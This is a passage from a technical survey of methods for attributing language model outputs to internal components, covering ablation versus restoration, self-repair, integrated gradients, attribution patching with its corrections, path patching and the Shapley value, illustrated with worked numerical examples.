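The interaction with the bypass is small when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. If the later computation is linear between the clean and corrupted states, the interaction is zero no matter how far M and the bypass move. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads from their clean to their corrupted activations on the name task, the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

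One study ranked all attention heads on several tasks, both by the effect of removing each head and by the effect of restoring it. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two methods put the heads in the same order.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name task, two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.92 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.60 |
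| Later year | GPT-2 small | 0.51 |
| Name task, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.51 |
| Name task, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The subject-verb prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, so activations change little between them and the removal and restoration scores nearly agree. At the other end of the table, a head's rank by removal barely predicts its rank by restoration. These figures come from exact interventions, so errors in a fast approximation cannot explain the disagreement.

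The dependence on prompts may explain why the problem received little attention at first. In an influential 2020 study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues used prompts that differed in a single pronoun. They found that the two scores were about equal and assumed there was no interaction.

Benchmarks can also hide this problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a network's weights, because the correct circuit is known. Tracr gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of changing different variables usually add up without interacting. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found that in 99 of them every interaction was below 0.00001. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half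 of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Good results on these models are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle the interactions in a trained language model.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller distinguishes two ways in which a network can have a spare cause. In overdetermination, several causes act at once and each would be enough to produce the effect alone, as when Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time. In preemption, one cause acts first and prevents the other from having an effect. For example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but his would have broken it if she had missed.

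In overdetermination, removing one component at a time identifies neither cause, but restoring one at a time identifies both. In preemption, restoration can also miss the spare component, because the spare did nothing during the clean run and its saved activation contains nothing useful to paste.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that this limitation is general. A score based only on a component's activation, its gradient and its single removal effect in the intact model may be the same for a fully dormant backup as for an irrelevant component. The solution is to remove the known causes first, then remeasure the removal effect of every other component. The change in a component's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including those that involve many components, so the analyst does not have to measure each one separately.

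The paper tested this on GPT-2 small by removing the three main heads that copy the name. This lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensated. Ranking the remaining heads by how much their effect grew placed a random backup head above a random other head with probability 0.941. The best score computed from the intact model did so with probability 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the growth ranking's probability to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed and not on general disturbance to the model.

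The method needs a known set of causes to remove. Mueller expects to find them by removing components one at a time, since removing the active cause should have some effect. This works only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup would leave the output unchanged and so hide the active cause as well. For overdetermination, he recommends both suppressing active components and activating inactive ones. He also rejects the argument that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many to search. Networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case a search by removal would consistently miss the same kinds.

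### Self-repair

Backup heads are one example of self-repair, in which later components partly make up for an ablated one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model answering factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer with the effect of ablating that layer. For most layers and prompts, ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct contribution alone would have done. They had expected it to do at least as much, since ablating a layer might also disrupt later ones. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP blocks that had been pushing against the answer pushed less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network and might have taught it to compensate.

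Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss. They identified two mechanisms:

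- **Rescaling.** The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but treat the figure as a rough indication.
- **Reduced erasure.** Some later neurons normally cancel part of what a head writes. When the head is gone, they have less to cancel. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in more than 40% of the cases examined.

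Reduced erasure and a true backup can give the first component the same score. In the table below, the first component writes 1 unit in both cases. The backup supplies 0.7 only if the first component is missing, while the eraser cancels 0.7 only if the first component is present.

| | Backup | Eraser |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the intact model | 1 | 0.3 |
| Output without the first component | 0.7 | 0 |
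| Output without the second component | 1 | 1 |
| Output without either | 0 | 0 |
| Removal effect of the first component | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Removal effect of the second component | 0 | −0.7 |
| Interaction term | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The interaction term is also the same in both cases, so a negative term does not prove that two components can replace each other. Removing both components distinguishes the cases, because the output falls by 1 with the backup but by only 0.3 with the eraser. An auditor who wants to stop the behavior has to disable the backup as well, but disabling the eraser would make the behavior stronger.

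Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. Instead of deleting a signal outright, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). Their task was to judge statements true or false, and they tested four models from different families. A later component's contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

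contribution = own part + slope × λ

A negative slope means that the component's contribution rises as the signal weakens. Both columns of the table fit this formula with a slope of −0.7. The backup's own part is 0.7, so its contribution rises from 0 at full signal to 0.7 with no signal. The eraser's own part is 0, so its contribution rises from −0.7 to 0. In this account, each component responds to its input in a fixed way and ablation changes that input, so no component detects the damage and switches on.

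Of the 81 neurons and similar units that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A unit that switched on at a threshold should have produced a bend. However, the researchers chose the 81 units because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for a whole model. The straight line also fails when the opposite signal becomes stronger than normal. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes.

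Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. The earlier estimate of 30% could still be correct, because it averages over heads in many layers on ordinary text. Rescaling is the only possible form of self-repair for heads with no later components to respond, whereas Ahmad and colleagues specifically studied how later components respond.

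Compensation also changes as an analyst removes more components. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed, one after another, ten of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. The backup response grew with each removal. Heads that suppress tokens the model already favors gradually stopped doing so, and by the tenth removal they had almost no suppression left to release. Compensation measured after one removal may therefore be a poor guide to compensation after ten.

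Rushing and Nanda consider self-repair less harmful for finding circuits than for measuring shares. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. But self-repair distorts any percentages an auditor publishes, because the hidden part varies from one component to another.

### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

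Since removal misses redundant components and restoration misses dependent ones, an analyst can use the disagreement to classify them. Chen and colleagues do this for the connections into each component, and call the additive type an ADDER gate. They prove which gates each experiment recovers in full:

| Gate | Search by removal | Search by restoration |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All inputs | One input or none |
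| OR | One input or none | All inputs |
| ADDER | All inputs | All inputs |

A search that removes each of an OR gate's two inputs separately, with the other intact, finds neither. A greedy search removes the first input and leaves it out because the output doesn't change. Removing the second input then destroys the output, so the search keeps it. Testing them in the other order would keep the first input instead. Two analysts can therefore report different circuits for the same model if they test its connections in different orders.

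Chen and colleagues run both searches and classify connections found only by removal as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. In GPT-2 small, the AND connections into a component usually came from heads with different functions, and the OR connections usually came from heads with the same function, as one would expect if heads with the same function were interchangeable.

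They then tested circuits built from both searches, with 100 to 5,000 connections, on the name task, the later-year task and a grammar task. Removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by removal alone, so it left fewer working alternatives in the model. The combined search also produced more similar circuits each time it was repeated. With 5,000 connections on the name task, circuits from repeated greedy searches by removal differed from each other by an average of 127 more connections than circuits from the combined search did. Circuits from a method that learns which connections to keep differed by about 510 more than those from the combined search.

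The combined circuits reproduced the model's behavior about as well as the old ones when run alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. The improvement matters mainly to an auditor who must find every route that supports a behavior in order to disable it.

The classification also depends on how strict each search is. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, ADDER connections are misclassified as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by making both searches keep the same number of connections, but the proportions of the three types still depend on the search method. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of each type, while the method that learns which connections to keep found mostly ADDER connections.

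In the five-part example, no single cutoff classifies every part correctly. Suppose an analyst keeps every part that scores at least 1.5, which gives A, C, D and E under removal and A, B and E under restoration. The analyst correctly classifies C and D as AND, B as OR and E as ADDER, but also classifies A as ADDER, even though it is redundant with B. Raising the cutoff above 2 corrects A but excludes E from both sets, because A and E have the same removal effect. Subtracting the restoration effect from the removal effect classifies all five correctly, giving −2.5 for A and B (OR), +3 for C and D (AND), and 0 for E (ADDER). In a larger model, though, a difference of 0 could also mean that a component is redundant with one part and dependent on another, and that the two interactions cancel.

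None of the three gates describes a component that pushes against the correct answer, such as an eraser. Heimersheim and Nanda call these negative components an unsolved problem for judging circuits, because a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can still reproduce the full output.

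## Following contributions along paths

A removal or restoration experiment measures each component in only one state of the rest of the model, so it counts joint effects more than once or not at all. Path methods instead follow how the change in output builds up. Some move the model gradually from the baseline to its actual state, and others trace the connections through which one component affects the next. Several of these methods guarantee that their scores add up to the total change in output, but others that use the same techniques do not.

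### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is the name for the plain sum of logit terms from the input token, the heads and the MLP blocks. It follows only the last step, from the residual stream to the logits, and scores each component by how far its output vector points in the direction that raises a chosen token's logit:

direct contribution = (component's output ÷ scale) · token direction

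The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The model divides the stream by the scale before the last matrix. The scale depends on every component, so the terms are independent of each other only if the analyst holds the scale fixed. They then add up to the logit, apart from constant biases. For a logit difference, the analyst uses the difference between the two token directions.

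A component's direct contribution excludes its effects through later components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the scores of early layers hard to interpret. Suppose that in the five-part example A and B feed a later component with a ceiling, D reads what C writes, and D and E write to the output. The direct contributions are then 5 for the ceiling component, 3 for D, 2 for E, and 0 for A, B and C. These sum to 10, but without the ceiling component they sum to only 5. An auditor who discards components that score zero would also discard A, even though removing A lowers the output by 2.

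Jantsch and colleagues' method sends the token direction backward through all the layers in one pass, so it credits indirect effects. But its approximation of the attention softmax gives up completeness for stability.

### Integrated gradients

Most path methods use gradients to credit components for indirect effects. The gradient of the output with respect to a value is the rate at which the output changes as that value changes. Multiplying the gradient by the value's change from the baseline estimates the effect of that change. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the value.

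The estimate can be badly wrong if the response is nonlinear. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output that rises with its only input until the input reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the input goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the input gets no credit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) warn in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that the estimate can also be too large. If a unit passes on only the part of its input above 1, an input of 1.1 produces an output of 0.1, but the gradient times the input is 1.1.

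Integrated gradients avoids both errors by using the gradients all the way from the baseline to the actual input. Let x′ be the baseline input, x the actual input and F the output. The analyst moves every input value in proportion along the straight line x′ + t(x − x′), with t rising from 0 to 1, and computes:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient of F with respect to input i along the line

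The proof that the scores are complete has three steps:

1. When t rises by a tiny amount dt, input i moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dt. By the chain rule, the output changes by the sum, over all inputs, of each input's gradient times its movement.
2. Adding up one input's terms over the whole line gives that input's score. Adding up all inputs' terms therefore gives the sum of the scores.
3. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up every small change in the output gives its final value minus its starting value. The scores therefore sum to F(x) − F(x′).

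The output can have corners, as it does in many networks, but it must be continuous. Accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 when the correct token's score rises above every other token's, and it is flat everywhere else. Its gradients are therefore all zero, and the method cannot divide it among the components.

A computer approximates the average over the whole line by averaging over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300. Completeness helps check the approximation, because if the scores don't add up to the known total, the analyst needs more points. A correct sum is weaker evidence that the approximation is accurate, since errors in different scores can cancel.

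### Other routes between the same two states

The proof works for any smooth path between the same endpoints, not just a straight line, as long as the analyst multiplies each input's gradient by that input's movement at each point on the path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that all such methods satisfy completeness, though they may treat identical inputs differently.

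In the five-part example, the straight path raises all five switches together. Until t reaches 2/3, A adds to the output at a rate of 4.5 and B at a rate of 3. Their combined contribution then stays at its ceiling, so A scores 3 and B scores 2. C's gradient is 3 times D's switch, and D's gradient is 3 times C's switch, so both gradients rise from 0 to 3 and average 1.5. E's gradient is always 2. The table compares these scores with those from three other paths and from a single gradient at the endpoint.

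| Method | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Switch on A, then B, C, D and E | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Switch on E, then D, C, B and A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| B and D lag behind (b = a², d = c²) | 3.34 | 1.66 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Gradient times activation at the actual input | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Every path divides the same 10 units. When parts are redundant, the one that moves first gets most of the credit, because the ceiling limits what the other can add. Most of the credit goes to the last one to move when parts need each other. E gets the same credit on every path because it doesn't interact with any other part. Averaging each part's credit over every order of switching parts on one at a time gives the Shapley value, which the next section covers.

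The endpoint gradient gives no credit to A and B, which together produce half of the output, because small changes to either one near the actual input don't affect the output. It also credits C and D with 3 units each for the 3 they produce jointly. These errors partly cancel, so the sum of 8 makes the scores look more accurate than they are.

The usual defense of the straight line is axiomatic. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles and values. They also cite a proof that path methods are the only ones with a short list of desirable properties, including completeness. To characterize path methods, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add the condition that no score may be negative if the output never falls on the way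 from the baseline to the input.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that these results strengthen the case for the straight line, but notes that each one fixes the type of method and the path in advance. The axioms also don't describe how a model computes its output. A transformer computes its layers in order and never passes through the half-strength states on the line. An auditor can therefore defend the straight path as an even-handed convention, but not as a record of the model's computation.

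### Conductance and cuts

Dhamdhere and colleagues extend the method from inputs to hidden units. The analyst still moves the input along the straight line, and records how each hidden unit's activation y changes on the way. The unit's conductance is the part of the output's change that flows through it:

conductance of y = accumulated sum of (gradient of F with respect to y × small change in y)

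They originally defined it as a sum over all inputs, which was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) used the chain rule in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* to show that the simpler formula above gives the same result.

The simpler formula also makes the proof of completeness short. If the input can affect the output only through one hidden layer, the output is a function of that layer's activations. As the input moves along its line, those activations follow a path from their baseline values to their actual values. This path is usually curved, but the earlier proof works for any path, so the conductances in the layer add up to the full change in the output.

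The guarantee applies only within a single layer. Suppose a unit u passes a signal to a unit v, and v passes it to the output, which rises from 0 to 10. Both u and v have a conductance of 10, because the whole increase flows through each of them. Each layer's total is correct, but adding the two layers together gives 20, and adding 12 such layers would give 120.

In a transformer, information passes through the layers and also around them, along the residual stream. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-layer network with such skip connections as its running example. To give this example numbers, suppose the input is 1 and the first layer adds a copy of it, so the stream becomes 2. The second layer reads the stream and adds four times its value, 8, which makes the output 10. If the input is 0, both layers add 0 and the output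 is 0.

A complete list of contributions must cover a cut, which is a set of components and connections that every path from input to output crosses exactly once. This network has four such cuts.

| Where the analyst cuts | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| At the first layer | First layer 5, stream around it 5 | 10 |
| Between the layers | Whole stream 10 | 10 |
| At the second layer | Second layer 8, stream around it 2 | 10 |
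| Just before the output | Input 1, first layer 1, second layer 8 | 10 |

The first layer's score is 5 in the top row because its one unit adds 1 to the output directly and 4 through the second layer. That 4 is also part of the second layer's 8, so adding the two layers' scores gives 13, which counts the 4 twice and leaves out the input's own direct contribution. The bottom row is direct logit attribution, which is complete because its terms form a cut through the final connections. It gives the first layer only its direct contribution of 1, instead of 5.

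In a real transformer, a cut through the heads of layer 7 must also include the residual stream that bypasses them, at every token position. If the model runs its attention heads before its MLP block, the heads and the MLP neurons of the same layer belong to different cuts.

An analyst who wants one complete list across many layers can integrate over switches instead of activations. Each component gets a switch that blends its absent value with whatever it computes from its current input, and the analyst raises all the switches together. The output is then a function of the switches alone, and no switch's setting depends on another's. The proof for inputs therefore applies, and the scores add up to v(all) − v(none) whichever layers the components are in. In the chain of two units, the output is 10 times the product of the two switches, so u and v score 5 each. For the same reason, C and D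 can share 3 units in the five-part example even if D reads what C writes.

This list is complete, but it gives equal credit to a unit that works out an answer and one that only relays it. The path also runs through states in which every component works at partial strength, and a model may compute very differently in those states than it normally does.

### Complete scores and the effects of removal

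Complete scores can still mispredict the effect of removing only some components, as they did for the OR and AND machines. Shrikumar and colleagues measured these errors in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They ablated the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations were furthest from their baseline values, then compared the actual change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores.

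In tests by Shrikumar and colleagues, conductance was no more accurate than a single gradient multiplied by the difference in activation. Its average error was 457.9 in one layer, compared with 457.3 for the gradient method, and 255.5 in the other, compared with 255.3. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes finite differences backward through the network, did better in both layers, with errors of 422.2 and 145.7. It is also complete, but it can score two networks differently even if they compute the same function. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the single gradient to do as well elsewhere.

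Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores with the effects of removing single filters, which are groups of neurons that detect one pattern, in an image classifier. Over 100 images, the correlation with these effects was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They consider the test biased, because removing one small part at a time is much like taking a gradient. Conductance was still useful for choosing which filters to remove, since removing the highest-scoring ones changed the classifier's answer after 3.7 filters on average.

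### Attribution patching

Language models have so many components that patching each one separately soon becomes impractical. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes estimating all the effects at once from a clean and a corrupted run:

estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) · gradient of the output in this run

Computing these estimates takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. He presents it as a way to find promising components, which the analyst then tests properly. It works fairly well for small changes, such as patching one head, but badly for large ones, such as patching the whole residual stream.

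Nanda notes that the scores of a layer's heads add up to the layer's score, but that the scores of heads in different layers, such as layers 7 and 8, can't be added in this way. Even within one layer, the sum only estimates the layer's effect and may differ from the measured effect.

The choice of run matters as much for gradients as it did for patching. In the five-part example, gradients from the actual run give 0, 0, 3, 3 and 2, whereas the exact removal effects are 2, 0.5, 3, 3 and 2. Gradients from the absent state give 4.5, 3, 0, 0 and 2. These equal the restoration effects because neither A nor B reaches the ceiling alone.

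### Which integrated versions are complete

Edge attribution patching applies the same estimate to the connections between components, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) combine this method with integrated gradients. They move the token embeddings from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, average the gradients along the way, and multiply the average by the total change in each activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scores whole components with the same formula.

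Despite its name, this version does not guarantee completeness for hidden components. Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, a hidden unit computes y = x², and the output is y². The output rises by 1, all of it through y, so the conductance of y is 1. The gradient with respect to y is 2y, or 2x², which averages 2/3 along the line. Multiplying this by the total change in y gives a score of 2/3. The score is too low because the formula averages the gradient evenly over x, while y changes fastest near the end, where the gradient is largest. The problem does not arise at the embeddings, because they move in a straight line.

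Hanna and colleagues also compare versions that move hidden activations. The simplest case moves one component's activation from its corrupted value to its clean value while later components recompute. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral then equals the output with the clean value minus the output with the corrupted value, which is the component's patching effect. Exact integration therefore reproduces the removal effects of the five-part example, which sum to 10.5.

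The table shows which scores would add up to the full change in the output if the analyst used enough steps.

| Version | What moves | Do the scores add up to the full change? |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | Inputs | Yes, over one cut |
| Hanna and colleagues' version | Token embeddings | Only for the connections that leave the embeddings |
| Single-component integration | One activation | No, each score is an exact patching effect |
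| Version by Marks and colleagues | All activations in one sublayer, such as a layer's heads | Only if the sublayer is the whole residual stream |
| Version by Miller and colleagues | All components at once | Not as Hanna and colleagues write it |
| Average of the clean and corrupted gradients | Nothing | No |
| Switches | All switches at once | Yes, over any list of components |

When the version by Marks and colleagues moves all the heads in a layer together, the heads' scores add up to the effect of patching that layer. This sum leaves out whatever the residual stream carries around the layer.

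Hanna and colleagues reconstructed Miller and colleagues' version from its code, and they call their own formula for it imprecise. The formula resembles the switches, but it multiplies each average gradient by the full difference between the clean and corrupted activations. In the chain of two units, u then scores 5 and v scores 10, for a total of 15. If each step used the component's current activation instead, both would score 5 and the list would be complete.

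In the five-part example, averaging the gradients at the two endpoints gives 2.25, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, for a total of 8.75. This divides the product of C and D correctly because their gradients rise in a straight line, but it doesn't account for where A and B reach their ceiling.

Even so, an incomplete version can find good circuits. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, integration produced circuits at least as faithful as those from the single gradient, and sometimes far better. In a grammar task, circuits from the single gradient failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because they missed the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block. Integration needed only five steps, and the average of the two endpoint gradients matched it on every task except the grammar task. But integration's errors in estimating patching effects were not consistently smaller than the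 single gradient's, so a faithful circuit is poor evidence that the scores used to find it are accurate shares.

Changing the path can also make circuits worse. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tests EAP-GP, a version whose path is designed to avoid regions where the gradient is flat. On the name task, the area under its faithfulness curve was −0.97, compared with 0.87 for the straight path.

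### Errors and corrections

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two reasons why attribution patching misses important components:

- **Saturated attention.** If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in what it looks for has almost no effect. Patching can make a large change and redirect the head, but the gradient does not show this.
- **Cancellation.** Suppose a component adds 1 unit directly and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −0.99, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.01 and the component looks unimportant.

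The corrected method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. To counter cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, computes a score each time, and averages the absolute values. AtP\* is therefore less likely to miss a component, but its scores have no sign, so they cannot add up to a total in which some contributions are negative.

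Kramár and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and measured how much computation each method needed to find and verify the most important components. Attribution patching beat the other fast methods, and AtP\* improved on it. This measure is relevant when searching for components, because verification exposes any that were wrongly flagged as important, but it does not show how inaccurate the scores are.

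Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured that directly. They compared estimates with exact patching effects for the five components with the largest effects, and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. Their own correction adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes along the patch:

corrected effect = gradient estimate + ½ × curvature along the patch

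This needs one more backward pass. For large patches, the analyst can split the change into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the errors in percent. Its integration column refers to moving one head's activation at a time.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integration, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
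| Later year, GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Name task, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Factual recall, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Name task, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run | 30.6 |

Five steps of the second-order method bring the error down to about 3% on the name task in two of the models. On factual recall, every method is still off by at least 40%. In Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that a one-step correction overshot and doubled the error. Integration would reach the exact effect with enough steps, but ten steps on a model with 8 billion parameters would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task.

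GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, changes how gradients pass through attention, where weight taken from one position automatically shifts to others. It did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but Zhang and Wang stress that it is meant to find faithful circuits, not to estimate the effect of patching one component. If GIM credits sources that can replace each other, its scores should differ from the effects of single patches, so this result is weak evidence against using it to find circuits.

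Most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the component's curvature was almost uncorrelated with that of the rest of the network, and a correction based only on the component's curvature produced errors above 750%. They therefore propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. One head that detects repeated names in GPT-2 small ranks 7th by true effect but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score is 1.32, above the suggested warning level of 0.3, and the second-order correction moves it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the same warning level flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were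 off by that much.

The correction assumes that the output curves smoothly, so it can fail where the output has sharp corners. In the five-part example, one step starting from the actual state still gives A and B scores of 0, because the output is flat there and has no curvature. With five steps, A scores 1.8 against a true removal effect of 2, but B still scores 0 instead of 0.5, because the output bends only in the last sixth of B's path.

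These errors all measure distance from the effects of patching one component at a time, so a correction that removed them entirely would reproduce those effects, including their double counting. An auditor who wants to know what happens when one component changes should use the best correction available. A more accurate correction doesn't help with dividing responsibility among components, which requires a complete method.

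### Tracing individual connections

Path patching measures the effect of a particular route through the network, whereas a component's score does not show where its influence goes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues redraw the network so that every route from input to output has its own copy of the input. They then feed a different prompt into the copies on the chosen routes and leave the rest unchanged.

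The two-layer network with an output of 10 has four routes. The route through both layers contributes 4, the route through only the first layer contributes 1, the route through only the second layer contributes 4, and the direct route contributes 1. These add up to 10 because every step is linear. Suppose instead that the second layer adds twice the square of its input. It still adds 8, but cutting either route into it halves its input and lowers the output by 6 instead of 4. Removing each route in turn then lowers the output by 6, 1, 6 and 1, which add up to 14. Dividing a model into routes therefore does not prevent double counting if the routes interact.

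Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found routes in a small transformer whose effects were not additive. They studied two induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They proposed a short list of important routes into each of the heads' three inputs: the query, which sets what a head looks for; the key, which it matches against; and the value, which it copies. On their scale, 100% means the model behaves normally and 0% means the result is as bad as ignoring the heads.

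| Input restricted to the proposed routes | Behavior explained |
|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% |
| Query | 48.7% |
| Key | 53.3% |
| All three | 28.2% |

The restrictions lose 35.9, 51.3 and 46.7 percentage points when imposed separately, a total of 133.9, but only 71.8 when imposed together, so much of the damage overlaps. These percentages come from averages of absolute changes in the model's loss, so they measure how well a list of routes reproduces the behavior and do not divide the output into shares. Adding more routes raised the percentage reproduced with all the restrictions in place to 73.5%. Even 100% would not prove that the list is complete. If identical components decide an output by majority vote, any majority of them explains everything and the rest look unnecessary.

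*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to show many connections at once. It replaces a model's MLP neurons with learned features. These only approximate the MLP outputs, so it adds error nodes to supply the difference and make the graph match the model's output on the chosen prompt. It also freezes the attention weights and normalization scales, so that the connections into any one node add up to that node's input.

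That sum includes the error nodes. If features supply 7 units of a logit of 10 and error nodes supply 3, a chart that rescales the features to 100% hides the fact that nearly a third of the logit is unexplained. Freezing the attention weights also hides contributions. In the name task, the resulting graph gives no credit to the four heads that steer the copying heads' attention.

Unpack, a method from *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), follows influences between components by starting with each component's direct logit contribution and passing this credit backward. It divides an attention head's credit among the positions the head read from, in proportion to what each supplied. It then splits the credit equally among the query, key and value, and passes it to the earlier components that wrote them. The equal split is a convention rather than a measured quantity.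 Credit passes through an MLP block's neurons in a similar way. The process continues until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

The same credit passes through many components on its way to the embeddings, so only the credit that arrives there should add up to the starting amount. Even there, Unpack conserves the total only approximately. Suppose two earlier components contribute +8 and −7 to some quantity. Dividing each contribution by their sum, 1, would give them 8 times and −7 times the available credit, and repeating this over many layers would make the scores grow out of control. Unpack therefore divides by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, which here is 0.8 × 15 = 12. The shares become 0.67 and −0.58, so only 8% of the credit moves on. This much cancellation is realistic, since it matches the median that Oskin found among direct contributions to a logit.

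On the name task, Unpack recovered the three connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching, including which of the three inputs each one used. It also gave high credit to first-layer components on every prompt. When the prompts no longer repeated a name, the circuit's components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the important sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency for first-layer components barely changed. First-layer components seem to contribute much the same thing whatever the task, so an auditor looking for the parts specific to a behavior should compare their credit with what they receive on a matched prompt without that behavior.

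## Averaging over combinations: the Shapley value

In the five-part example, a part's credit on a path depended on when it switched on. A scored 4.5 if it switched on before B and 2 if it switched on afterward. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging a part's credit over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In a network, the players are components, and a coalition is the set of active components.

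### The formula and its total

For a network with n parts, the Shapley value of part i is:

score of i = sum over all sets S without i of weight(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

weight(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!

The term in square brackets is i's marginal contribution to S, the change in the output when i switches on after exactly the parts in S. The weight is the fraction of all n! orders in which this happens. The parts in S can come before i in |S|! orders, and the other n − |S| − 1 parts can follow i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

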